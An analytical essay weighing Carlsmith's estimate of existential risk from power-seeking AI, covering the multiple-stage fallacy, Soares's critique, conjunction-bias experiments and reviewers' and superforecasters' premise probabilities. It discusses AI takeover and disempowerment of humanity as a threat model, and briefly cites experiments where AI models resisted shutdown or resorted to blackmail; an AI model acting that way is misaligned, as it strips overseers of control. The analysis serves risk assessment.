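The remaining mistake is a preference for middling probabilities. Someone who is reluctant to go above 80% for anything will give ten stages a combined chance of at most 11%, even if all ten are nearly certain. A skeptic who wants a low answer can get one by listing more stages. Yudkowsky thought people who had read a lot about overconfidence were most at risk of this mistake, since they had learned to distrust probabilities as high as 95%.

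Some readers of his post fairly objected to the name because it suggests that dividing an event into stages is itself a fallacy. A critic can then dismiss an estimate by counting its steps, without finding an error in any of them. Carlsmith listed all three dangers in his report and cited Yudkowsky. He added that a bias in one method of estimation doesn't show that some other method is better.

### Could a pull towards 50% explain the 5%?

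In his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares turned the preference for middling numbers into a rule of thumb. If a person divides an argument into n steps and tries to look reasonably uncertain about each one, the steps get about 50% each, and the total comes out near

(1/2)^n, or 1 in 2^n.

Soares worried that the probabilities in Carlsmith's report were mostly a product of the multiple-stage fallacy. In his example, six steps at 50% each give 1.6%, while three give 12.5%. The report's six-premise version and its shorter three-premise version both end at about 5%, which is between Soares's two figures and close to their geometric mean, 4.4%.

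Carlsmith found signs of this bias in his own numbers too. His quick estimates for the three-premise version multiplied to 77%. For the six premises he gave 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He concluded that he hadn't fully corrected for the bias.

There is experimental evidence that people asked to state probabilities give answers too close to 50%. *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) describes a test with 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. For each quantity, one group had to name a value that they were 90% sure was too high, or one that they were 90% sure was too low. A second group saw the first group's typical answers and stated the odds that those values were too high or too low. Odds of 9 to 1 would have matched the first group's 90%, but the second group's median answer was 3 to 1, or 75%. Measured against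 the true values, the first group was overconfident and the second too cautious. Carlsmith's task was more like the second group's, since he had to say how likely a fixed claim was.

A forecaster who is slightly too cautious at each stage can get a lower overall estimate when the event is split into more stages. Suppose an event requires six stages, each with a 90% chance, so its true probability is 53%. If the forecaster says 75% for each stage, the product is 18%. With the same bias toward 50%, the forecaster would get 31% by judging three longer stages and 52% by judging the whole event at once.

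The same experiment suggests a rough test of Carlsmith's total. Squaring odds of 3 to 1 takes them back to 9 to 1, and one can square the odds for each of his six premises in the same way.

| Premise | Carlsmith's credence | With the odds squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible by 2070 | 65% | 78% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 94% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 31% |
| 4. Failures above $1 trillion | 65% | 78% |
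| 5. Disempowerment of humanity | 40% | 31% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 99.7% |
| Product | 5.1% | 5.3% |

Correcting for a pull towards 50% hardly changes the final estimate. The correction lowers the probabilities of premises 3 and 5, which are below 50%, and this almost cancels the increases in the other four. Correcting only those four would give 9%, but a preference for middling numbers gives no reason to treat premises 3 and 5 differently.

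Soares gives premises 3 and 5 probabilities of 90% and 95%. Caution can lower a 90% to 75% or 60%, but it can't take it below 50%, to Carlsmith's 40%. So the two men disagree about AI, or about how much the earlier premises should change one's mind, and not just about how confidently to state a shared opinion.

The fact that 5% falls between 1.6% and 12.5% is also weak evidence, because that range is wide enough to include the views of many people who have thought carefully about each step. The agreement between Carlsmith's two versions doesn't answer the charge either, since he deliberately made them consistent. But it is a problem for Soares's rule, because three middling numbers would have pulled the short version up towards 12.5%. To reach 5% with three premises, Carlsmith needed an average of about 37% for each, which is lower than someone would choose merely to look uncertain.

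### Routes that the premises leave out

How much the missing routes matter depends on what share of the possible catastrophes satisfies all six premises. The full risk is

5.1% / (the share of catastrophes in which every premise is true).

If the share is 80%, the full risk is 6.4%, and if it is 50%, the full risk is 10.3%. Carlsmith's suggestion of adding a percentage point or two implies a share between 72% and 84%.

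In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith argued that nearly any scenario in which AI permanently takes power from people will satisfy the premises about APS systems existing, damage exceeding a trillion dollars, and humanity being disempowered. The most likely exceptions to his other premises are scenarios where the incentives to build such systems are weak, or where alignment is fairly easy but people fail at it anyway. He didn't think these made up close to half of the risk.

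Soares had in mind mainly the accidental deployment of systems that nobody found attractive, along with unusual violations of individual clauses that are hard to list in advance. He may be right, but such cases would have to be very common to explain his disagreement with Carlsmith. If missing routes alone raised the estimate from 5% to 77%, fewer than one catastrophe in fourteen would satisfy all the premises, yet Soares himself gives a 69% chance that all the premises are true.

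### When a claim really has many parts

Carlsmith's main reply was that some claims deserve a tiny probability because they have many parts. His example was a prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. The right way to judge this prediction is to estimate the probability of each part and multiply. Someone who refuses to multiply, for fear of the multiple-stage fallacy, will assign the prediction far too high a probability. Many forecasts about technology are also improbable because they have many parts, though less obviously.

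This is why Carlsmith warns that squeezing an argument into very few premises, or judging the conclusion directly, can hide how many conditions the conclusion depends on. He thought three premises were close to the minimum for the argument about AI: powerful AI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it. Reasonable people can be unsure about each of these separately, so listing all three doesn't stretch the argument. He thought the same was true of his six premises.

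A jar of jelly beans is the opposite extreme from the lottery. The beans are all red, all green or all blue, and each color is equally likely. The chance of drawing 100 blue beans in a row is one third, because if the first bean is blue, the rest must be too, and each of the other 99 factors is 100%. Using a hundred stages causes no error if the forecaster conditions each draw on the earlier ones, but a forecaster who ignores them and multiplies 100 factors of one third gets about 2 in 10^48.

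Most arguments are somewhere between the lottery and the jar. Carlsmith thought the skill lies in dividing an argument so that it shows how much its premises really depend on each other. If several premises share a cause, the cause should become a premise. In Trump's case, the cause might have been that he was a very effective campaigner. A forecaster would have done better to ask how likely that was, how Trump would do if it was true, and how he might win even if it wasn't. For AI, Carlsmith's candidates for a shared cause included fast takeoff and a civilization that is generally incompetent at handling problems.

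Soares accepted that some arguments have this many-part structure, but he objected that Carlsmith had applied it to the wrong outcome. Soares thinks several things must go right for humanity to survive, whereas Carlsmith lists several things that must go wrong for it to perish. Soares argued that a person who reasons from such a list will overestimate the chance of survival unless they are very good at moving their later probabilities far from 50%. He saw no evidence that Carlsmith had done this.

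### Learning from whoever predicted the early stages

Another shared cause, unrelated to AI itself, is that somebody else may understand the subject better. People usually estimate a risk like this because others are already worried about it. If the early premises come true, and the worried people had given them higher probabilities than the estimator did, that is evidence for their whole way of thinking, so their opinion about the next premise should count for more.

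Soares argued that if the first stages of a forecast come true, some underlying force probably connects all of them. Carlsmith saw the same point in his own example, a prediction that you will win the lottery just before New Year's Day and later come to harm in the sea. If you win, you should start to suspect that the predictor has uncanny foresight, and stay out of the sea. For the premises about AI, the first such link Carlsmith suggested was that Yudkowsky is right about things in general.

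The effect can be large. Soares's numbers give the first four premises a 73% chance of all being true, and Carlsmith's give 13.5%. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that Carlsmith starts out 10% confident that Soares's numbers are the right ones and 90% confident in his own. If all four premises then come true, his confidence in Soares should rise to 37%, because Soares had made that outcome more than five times as likely. The probability of premise 5 becomes

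37% × 95% + 63% × 40% = 61%,

instead of 40%. Following this through all six premises gives a total of 11.5%.

This kind of update is hard to do in one's head. Someone who doubts that AI will seek power can imagine being wrong about that without acquiring the reasoning of the person who was right. They then judge the next premise with the same instincts that were wrong about the last one. The remedy is to give some weight to the other person's estimate without fully understanding it, much as a sensible investor who keeps losing money to the same trader becomes wary of the next bet, even with a new argument for it.

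However, the rival's record has to justify that weight. Someone who was right about how fast AI would improve is only slightly more likely to be right about whether it will want power. Carlsmith made a similar point, that the difficulty of alignment seems to have no real connection with when AI arrives or how well society responds. The outcome of a premise also helps to decide between the two sides only to the extent that they disagreed about it. Events up to the end of 2026 have mostly borne out the first two premises, to which Soares gave a combined 85% and Carlsmith 52%. In the invented example, that raises the confidence in Soares from 10% to about 15%. Most of the difference between them is in premises 3, 4 and 5, which events haven't settled.

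Carlsmith may also have given some weight to people like Soares already when he chose his numbers.

### Who else estimates in stages

Yudkowsky wrote that he had never used this style of reasoning and didn't recommend it. His worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work for Kaufman. Yudkowsky called the estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious".

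Kaufman answered in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). His probabilities had been conditional, as a footnote explained. He agreed that it is hard to imagine the earlier stages vividly enough, but he had tried. For instance, he gave a low probability to the worry that running a simulation of him would be too expensive, because a civilization that could scan his brain would probably have very cheap computers. He could see only one serious path from freezing to revival. He thought physical revival had less than a 0.1% chance, because the chemicals that protect frozen tissue are so toxic. He also hadn't been looking for a low answer. He wanted cryonics to work, and he had chosen in advance the probability at which he would sign up.

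He did concede that his first version had too many categories for "other" problems, which together gave a 75% chance of failure. He corrected this in a later version, but Yudkowsky still regarded the model as a trick.

Kaufman also pointed out that businesses often estimate in stages. To predict how many people who see an advertisement will buy the product, they estimate what share will click on it, what share of those will open an account, and so on. He says the results are imperfect but much better than a single guess. This is a good defense of multiplying in general, but it helps Carlsmith less. A business can count how many of the people who reached one step went on to the next, so its probabilities are automatically conditional, like the flood rate among rainy days. Carlsmith can't do the same, because there is no record of worlds in which AI caused a trillion dollars of damage.

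Skilled forecasters seem to use the method too. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a reader quoted a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, which ran forecasting tournaments. The participant said that the project's top forecasters had used the method "all the time", and he didn't recall anyone thinking it inaccurate. One person's memory is weak evidence, and it doesn't show whether the forecasters did well because of the method or in spite of it. But people with such good records are unlikely to have relied on a technique that always fails.

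### What psychologists have found

Experiments on combined events mostly count against Yudkowsky's charge. People who judge the combination as a whole tend to rate it too likely, and multiplying the probabilities of its parts would correct this.

In *Evaluation of Compound Probabilities in Sequential Choice*, the psychologists Cohen, Chesnick and Haran (1971) noted how often success depends on a series of correct choices, such as which transport to take at each stage of a journey. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which people could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, with the marble put back each time. Most preferred the seven draws, although these gave them a 48% chance of winning, compared with 50% for the single draw. They made the opposite mistake when one success was enough. Most preferred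 the half-red bag to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, which has a 52% chance of winning.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the probability of a single draw and don't adjust it enough. Maya Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973) reached the same conclusion from choices between gambles of this kind. *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* (Beyth-Marom, 1981) found that people also overestimate combinations of one-off events, whether or not one event helps to cause another. This result is more relevant to Carlsmith's estimate, because his premises are one-off events and most lead to the next.

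The error can be big. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, had 29 students in Basel watch a computer draw marbles from five boxes, then estimate the chance of drawing particular marbles from one box or from two. On average, their estimates were three or four percentage points too high for single boxes and 17 or 18 points too high for pairs. About half of their answers for pairs rated two things together as more likely than one of them alone, which breaks a basic rule of probability. Watching more draws didn't reduce the overestimate, but keeping the single probabilities in view did in a second experiment.

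Most of the students seemed to be averaging the probabilities instead of multiplying them. The model that best fit their answers gives the smaller probability a weight of, say, 80% and the larger 20%. For boxes with chances of 50% and 80%, it produces 56%, while the right answer is 40%.

These studies support writing the premises down and multiplying, as Carlsmith did. They are much weaker evidence about whether his numbers were any good, because people in the marble experiments could learn the chances of each event. The draws were also independent, so participants never had to update on earlier stages, which Yudkowsky considers the hardest part. The studies also don't show that a person asked directly about AI catastrophe will overestimate its probability, since they may not think of it as a combination of events.

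Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed in *Support Theory* (1994) that the way a question describes an event also affects how likely people think it is. They give a possibility a higher probability when it is split into a list of specific cases, and a lower one when the alternative is split that way. For example, a person will usually find "a car crash, a fall, a fire or some other accident" more likely than "an accident", although the two mean the same thing.

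This suggests that Carlsmith's estimate may be too low. Catastrophe requires all six of his premises to be true, so humanity escapes if any one is false. The systems might never be feasible, nobody might want them, or alignment might be easy. A reader who goes through the premises therefore sees survival divided into six specific cases, while catastrophe remains a single case. If the theory applies here, the list will make survival seem more likely than it otherwise would. Kaufman's first cryonics estimate, which lists many kinds of "other" failure, seems to show the same effect. Listing several ways for AI to take over would instead make catastrophe seem more likely.

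Tversky and Kahneman observed that people are too optimistic about plans because a plan succeeds only if every step does. They also observed that people underestimate the danger of a nuclear reactor failing because it fails if any essential part does. Carlsmith treats AI takeover like a plan, but Soares thinks human survival is like one. The experimental findings can support either of them, depending on which comparison one accepts.

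Pessimists are open to the same charge. In the dialogue *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a character called Doomimir supposes that two dozen things will change once AI is too powerful to correct, and says that people can't prepare for all of them on the first try. Another character, Simplicia, asks whether he is using the same reasoning he mocks in others. She has a point, because the result depends on how the precautions are related. If 24 precautions each work 90% of the time and fail independently, they will all work only 8% of the time. But if they all depend on whether the developers understand what they have built, the chance that they all work could be much closer to 90%.

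## What reviewers and superforecasters estimated

Twelve invited reviewers and a panel of superforecasters have given their own probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises. The reviewers' overall estimates range from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, although they gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did.

### The invited reviewers

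Open Philanthropy asked for the reviews. Carlsmith (2021) published those whose writers agreed to make them public, along with his replies, in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Most appeared in December 2021, and he added Eli Lifland's in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023. An academic economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public.

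Four of the twelve are philosophers: Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, Thorstad and David Wallace. Soares, Garfinkel, Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Neel Nanda all worked on AI risk then or soon afterwards. Aschenbrenner came from outside the debate. The two anonymous reviewers are a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist. A foundation that was already worried about AI chose these people, so their disagreements are more informative than their average, which is weak evidence of what experts in general think.

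On the review form, respondents gave a probability for each premise in order, given the earlier ones. They then gave a rough overall probability, which didn't have to equal the product of the six. In the table below, "Product" is each person's six answers multiplied together, and "Stated" is their overall figure.

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
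| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous 2 (computer scientist) | >99% | 50% | none | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | – | <0.001% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 1.7% | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 (software engineer) | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
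| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| *Carlsmith* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | 69% | >77% |

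Wallace skipped premise 6, so multiplying his other estimates amounts to giving it a probability of 100%. Soares's six numbers are quick guesses from his written comments, and his overall figure starts from a three-premise version of the argument.

Seven reviewers gave a lower overall probability than Carlsmith's 5%, and five gave a higher one. The reviewers' median was just under 3%.

### Which premises produce the spread

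Everyone with a total of 2% or less gave at least one premise a probability of 20% or less, and nobody with a higher total did. Garfinkel most doubted that aligned systems would be much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still attractive to deploy, Wallace that APS systems would arrive by 2070 (premise 1), and the anonymous engineer that failures would do a trillion dollars of damage (premise 4). Wallace and the engineer both reached 2% from very different estimates. Wallace put premise 1 at 10% and premise 4 at 95%, while the engineer put them at 90% and 10%.

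Thorstad's total is about 230,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, mostly because he put premise 3 at 0.1%, 400 times lower than Carlsmith's figure, and premise 5 at 0.5%, 80 times lower. One commenter under the reviews laughed at the result. Another replied that extreme probabilities aren't wrong in principle, since anyone who considers millions of possibilities must give most of them tiny ones. That is true, but 0.1% for premise 3 means being 99.9% sure that alignment won't be much harder, even assuming that APS systems are feasible and strongly wanted. The experiments on shutdown and blackmail make that confidence hard to defend.

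Overall estimates can differ greatly without extreme answers on individual premises. The product of Kokotajlo's probabilities is more than a hundred times Garfinkel's, yet the two differ by at most a factor of five on any one premise. The largest gap is on premise 3 (75% against 15%), followed by premise 5 (95% against 30%) and premise 1 (77% against 30%). Smaller differences on the other three premises, all in the same direction, account for the rest of the overall gap.

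Events have since weakened the doubts about timing. If premise 1 is raised to 95% and nothing else changes, Garfinkel's product rises from 0.4% to 1.3%, Aschenbrenner's from 0.5% to 2%, and Wallace's from 1.7% to 16%. Wallace might not accept the 16%. He suspected that people would have to understand an AI's goals fairly well before they could build an APS system, so early arrival might have changed his answer on alignment too.

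All the reviewers had read Carlsmith's probabilities before giving their own, which probably moved some answers closer to his. Four of them gave premise 2 exactly his 80%. In his answers to Open Philanthropy, Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's figures for premises 2, 3 and 4. By contrast, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah reported in the Alignment Newsletter (2021) that he had filled in his own numbers without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%. He then decided that he had been too low on premise 4 and moved to about 4%. So at least one person got close to 5% without being influenced by Carlsmith's numbers, though he used Carlsmith's premises.

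### The superforecasters

The second exercise used people chosen for their forecasting records. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by a cryptocurrency exchange, started it in 2022. When the exchange collapsed, Open Philanthropy took over and recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a company that organizes superforecasters.

Twenty-one superforecasters reviewed the report in September 2022, each working alone. Good Judgment classed ten of them as AI experts. It then posted the questions on a platform where the forecasters could see and challenge one another's views, and other superforecasters joined in. In May 2023 it reopened the questions for a last round. The final figures are the medians of everyone's most recent forecasts.

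| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Median working alone, 2022 | Final median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible by 2070 | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Failures above $1 trillion | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment of humanity | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
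| Product of the column | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Stated total | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The final panel gave the first three premises together a 42% chance, twice Carlsmith's 21%. Its lower estimate for premise 4 slightly more than offsets this. Multiplied together, the panel's medians for the first four premises imply a 10% chance that misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, close to Carlsmith's 13.5%.

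The panel and Carlsmith disagree most on premise 5, the chance that people would not regain control after AI had already done enormous harm. Carlsmith puts it at 40% and the panel at 5%. Using the panel's figure in his calculation lowers his total from 5.1% to 0.6%. Both estimates are hard to check because nobody has a track record of predicting events like this.

The superforecasters also disagreed more widely than the medians suggest. When they worked alone, their estimates ranged from 0.001% to 100% for premise 4 and from 0% to 70% for premise 5. The ten AI experts had a median of 13.5% for premise 4, compared with 40% for the others. Five of the 21 superforecasters gave a total probability of 5% or more, and the highest was 15%.

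### A split over premise 6

The panel's 40% for premise 6 is odd. It means that if AI systems permanently took power from nearly everyone, this would probably not be an existential catastrophe. Few of the superforecasters seem to have held a view close to 40%. In the first round, nine put premise 6 at 95% or more, eight put it at 20% or less, and only four were in between. When a group is split like this, a few people changing their estimates can move the median a long way, which may be why it fell from 76.5% to 40% between rounds.

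Some of the low answers may come from misreading the questions. One superforecaster gave 7%, 5% and 6% for the last three premises and 5% overall. If those were conditional probabilities, the overall figure should have been 0.007%, the product of that person's six answers. The answers make more sense as three estimates of roughly the same thing, the overall chance that AI causes a disaster. Another gave 15% for premise 5, 10% for premise 6 and 15% overall, though the six answers multiply to 0.4%. Both people seem to have given unconditional probabilities for the later premises, when the questions asked how likely each premise was if the earlier ones were true.

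Premise 6 is a question about values, and a good forecasting record is weak evidence of good judgment about values. A person could sincerely give the premise a low probability, for instance because they think AI systems would use the future well. Multiplying Carlsmith's 95% for premise 6 by the panel's medians for the other premises gives 0.5%.

### Does a slow takeoff explain the 5%?

A person who expects a slow takeoff has good reason to give premise 5 a low probability, and Aschenbrenner makes this link in his review. He told Open Philanthropy that "we are doomed" if somebody in a garage could suddenly build an advanced APS system in today's world. He also said that research into how likely such a sudden takeoff is, or how likely many systems are to sustain deception for a long time, could change his estimate substantially. His 20% for premise 5 is therefore mostly a judgment that fast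 takeoff is unlikely, and it should do little to reassure someone who expects one.

The panel's figures fit this explanation less well. A slow takeoff should also make alignment easier, yet the panel put premise 3 at 58%, well above Carlsmith's 40%. It seems to have expected that people would find the technical problem hard but still keep its consequences under control. Forecasters who trusted governments, companies and ordinary caution could expect this unless they thought takeoff would be very fast.

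Good Judgment also asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist. The final median probabilities were 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. A late arrival leaves less time for a catastrophe before 2070, which may account for some of the panel's low total. It does not imply a slow takeoff, since AI could arrive late and then advance very quickly.

### The same panel's 6%

For the last additional question, which did not use the six premises, forecasters assumed that AGI would exist by 2070 and estimated the chance that loss of control over it would drive humanity extinct or drastically curtail its potential by 2200. Their median estimate was 6%.

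If the first premise is granted, Carlsmith's other premises give a risk of about 8% by 2070. That is much closer to the panel's 6% than his overall estimate of 5% is to the panel's 1%. The two sides still disagree, though, because the panel's question covers an extra 130 years.

The 6% also depends less on forecasts about timing. In 2023, a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and a 6% chance of catastrophe if it came implied a 2.4% risk from AGI. At the end of 2026, a 95% chance of AGI by 2070 is easier to defend, and combined with the same panel's 6% it implies a 5.7% risk. Anyone deferring to the superforecasters today should therefore be careful about quoting their 1%.

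The questions that produced the 1% and 6% estimates cover different periods and define the technology differently, so the gap doesn't prove that splitting the question into stages lowered the panel's answer. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, his October 2023 response to the panel, Carlsmith notes that these differences make the panel's 80% for APS systems by 2070 compatible with its 40% for AGI, though he wonders whether the definitions differ enough to justify so large a gap.

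### Why Carlsmith moved only slightly

In the same response, Carlsmith wrote that he had updated only somewhat towards the panel. The written arguments he had read so far hadn't moved him much, and he wasn't sure how far to trust bare numbers from superforecasters on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he did.

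The last reason is valid but limited. If higher numbers from the panel would have raised his estimate, lower ones have to reduce it, but the reduction can be small if he expected them. Suppose he had thought the panel's numbers were 75% likely to be lower than his, and that a higher result would have raised his estimate by three percentage points. A lower result should then reduce it by one point, because 75% × 1 = 25% × 3. Carlsmith hadn't written down a forecast of the panel's result, but he thought he would have said it was more likely to be lower than his own estimate.

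His first reason is weaker, as he recognized. Most people in this debate know the same considerations but weigh them differently. If good forecasters are better at weighing them, that skill would show in their estimates but perhaps not in their written arguments. He counted the panel's result, along with the muted response of financial markets and academic economists to the prospect of explosive growth from AI, as a reason to be somewhat more skeptical of his own view.

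The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored a separate tournament from 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, which gives no reason to prefer either group's forecasts. Those questions also covered only about three years, and accuracy over that period may not carry over to questions about the 2060s.

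### Direct evidence that multiplying lowers the answer

Some people have given both a multiplied estimate and a direct one, so one can compare the two.

Garfinkel's answers multiplied to 0.4%. In a comment on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he wrote that the figure surprised him and he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. He thought the number of premises might have biased his answer downward, even if the argument does have many parts. Carlsmith agreed that this was possible and said he was thinking about how to deal with it.

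Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% overall and cited the multiple-stage fallacy as a reason for the difference. With his 77% for premise 1, the other five premises would need to average about 97% to reach 65%. His overall estimate may also include catastrophes in which one of the premises is false.

Soares's gap was smaller. In his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he got 69% from six premises and 77% from three. He had predicted the direction of the gap before doing the calculation, which makes this a fair test of his own habits, but he was also the person most convinced that the bias exists.

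Lifland argued in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that Carlsmith's framing, which breaks down the risk as a catastrophe to avoid, may lead Carlsmith, the reviewers and readers to estimates that are too low. Lifland's own numbers don't show this effect, since his overall estimate of 30% equals the product of his premise probabilities, though he put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by any route at 35–40%.

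The superforecasters' survey included an explanation of the worry about multi-stage estimates and a question about whether each person's multiplied figure differed significantly from the one they would have given directly, and in which direction. As a rough check, their stated totals from the first round can be compared with the products of their six answers. For 13 of the 21, the two match, give or take rounding. Four stated a higher total than their product and one a lower total (12% against 16%). The other three gave totals too vague to compare, such as "20% or around 0%".

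Of the four people whose stated totals were higher than the product of their answers, two are the ones who seem to have misread the conditional questions. A third gave two sets of answers, for two meanings of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged them premise by premise, which can create a gap by itself. Only the fourth shows a plain difference, with a stated total of 5% and a product of 2.8%. The 13 matches don't show that multiplying is unbiased either, because most of those people probably multiplied their answers and wrote down the result without making a separate direct estimate.

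The evidence that multiplying probabilities biases estimates downward is real but limited. Garfinkel, Kokotajlo and Soares all got lower estimates by multiplying than by judging the risk directly, by factors of about five, one and a half, and just over one, respectively. We also can't tell from such a gap which estimate is wrong. In laboratory studies, people overestimate the probability of combined events when they judge them as a whole, so Garfinkel's direct estimate of a couple of percent may have been too high and his product of 0.4% more accurate.

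### Why 0.2% against 1% proves little

The final panel's medians for the premises multiply to 0.2%, while its median total was 1%. This fivefold gap doesn't by itself show bias, because the product of the medians can differ greatly from the median of the forecasters' individual products, even if every forecaster is perfectly consistent.

The product of the median estimates for each premise can be higher or lower than the median of the forecasters' own products. If one forecaster gives two premises 90% and 10%, another gives them 10% and 90%, and a third gives both 50%, the median for each premise is 50% and the medians multiply to 25%. But the forecasters' own products are 9%, 9% and 25%, with a median of 9%. If the three instead give 80% and 50%, 50% and 80%, and 10% and 10%, the medians still multiply to 25%, but the forecasters' own products are 40%, 40% and 1%, with a median of 40%.

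This effect was large in the first round. The product of the medians was 0.9%, but the median of the individual products was about 0.14%, because people who gave a high number to one premise often gave a very low one to another. This sixfold gap came entirely from how the estimates were combined. The median stated total in that round was 0.3%, so the product of medians was above the stated total, whereas in the final round it was below. A bias in how people think about stages is unlikely to have reversed in eight months.

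For a risk like this, the median also discards a lot of information. Eighteen superforecasters each gave a single number as their first-round total. The median was 0.3%, but the average was 2.6%, because a few of them were much more worried than the rest. Someone who thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right should use the average.

### Reviewers who worry about one premise worry about others

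Invited reviewers who gave one premise a high probability tended to give others high probabilities too. This is clearest for premises 3 and 5, for which ten reviewers gave definite numbers on the form. All five who gave premise 3 at least 65% gave premise 5 at least 50%. Of the other five, only Wallace gave premise 5 more than 50%. The rank correlation between the two premises is 0.83, where 1 would mean the reviewers fall in the same order on both and 0 would mean no relationship. Premises 2 and 4 are also positively correlated, at 0.68. Premises 1 and 4 have a slight negative correlation, −0.35, mainly because of the answers from Wallace and the anonymous engineer.

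This pattern can appear even when people judge correctly how closely the premises are connected, though some critics of multiplication treat it as a sign that they underestimate the connection. Suppose Ann thinks powerful AI will be nearly impossible to control and gives two premises 90% each, while Bob thinks it will be easy and gives them 10% each. Their answers correlate perfectly, yet both may have correctly estimated the second premise conditional on the first. Bob has made a mistake only if he should have raised his second number to account for the first premise being true, and didn't. Comparing his numbers with Ann's can't show whether he made that mistake. To find out, one would have to ask Bob what he would think if the first premise were true, or see what he thinks if it turns out to be true.

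The correlation matters more for a third person who doesn't know whether to believe Ann or Bob. As with fast and slow takeoff, averaging the estimates for each premise and then multiplying gives too low a total, in this case 25%. The correct total is 41%, the average of Ann's 81% and Bob's 1%.

Multiplying the ten reviewers' average answers to the six premises gives 5.6%, very close to Carlsmith's total, while averaging their ten separate products gives 10.2%. For a reader who trusts all ten equally, the right figure is 10.2%, and averaging each premise first gives only a little over half of it. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's estimates account for nearly three quarters of the 10.2%, so that figure depends heavily on how seriously one takes those two reviewers.

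This pattern is much weaker among the superforecasters. For the 20 who gave numbers for both premises 3 and 5, the same correlation is only 0.24, which could easily be due to chance. Many of the invited reviewers had spent years in a debate with recognizable camps, which the superforecasters had less reason to join, and a person's camp may shape all of their answers.

### Carlsmith's revision

In May 2022, before he saw the panel's results, Carlsmith added a note to his report saying that his own estimate was now above 10%. Shorter timelines can't explain the whole increase, because setting premise 1 to 100% would have raised his 2021 product only to 7.9%. He must also have become more worried about a later premise, or about routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out.

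When Carlsmith responded to the superforecasters in October 2023, he compared their 1% estimate with his original 5% and gave no new figure. By then he had reported an estimate "above 10%", which was at least ten times theirs.

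## Other ways to divide the same risk

If dividing the risk into six premises makes Carlsmith's estimate too low, a different division might give a better one. Several people, including Carlsmith, have proposed alternatives. Some remove a bias, but others only move it to a different step or reverse its direction.

### Carlsmith's own rewordings

In the appendix to his report, Carlsmith cuts the argument to three premises: APS systems become feasible by 2070 (65%), aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive (35%), and the misaligned ones disempower humans on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe (20%). Multiplying these probabilities gives 4.6%.

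He also words the long and short versions as arguments for survival. In the short one, the reader estimates the chance that APS systems won't be feasible (35%), the chance that alignment won't be much harder if they are (65%), and the chance that misaligned systems won't cause a catastrophe if it is (80%). Humanity escapes if any one of these turns out true, so the total is

35% + (65% × 65%) + (65% × 35% × 80%) = about 95%.

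Each estimate here is 100% minus its counterpart in the original version, so the total had to be 100% minus 4.6%. Carlsmith doubted that the exercise did much to reduce bias, because he was already used to thinking in six premises. The appendix shows that his numbers are consistent, but it can't show that he would have reached 5% if he had started from one of the other versions.

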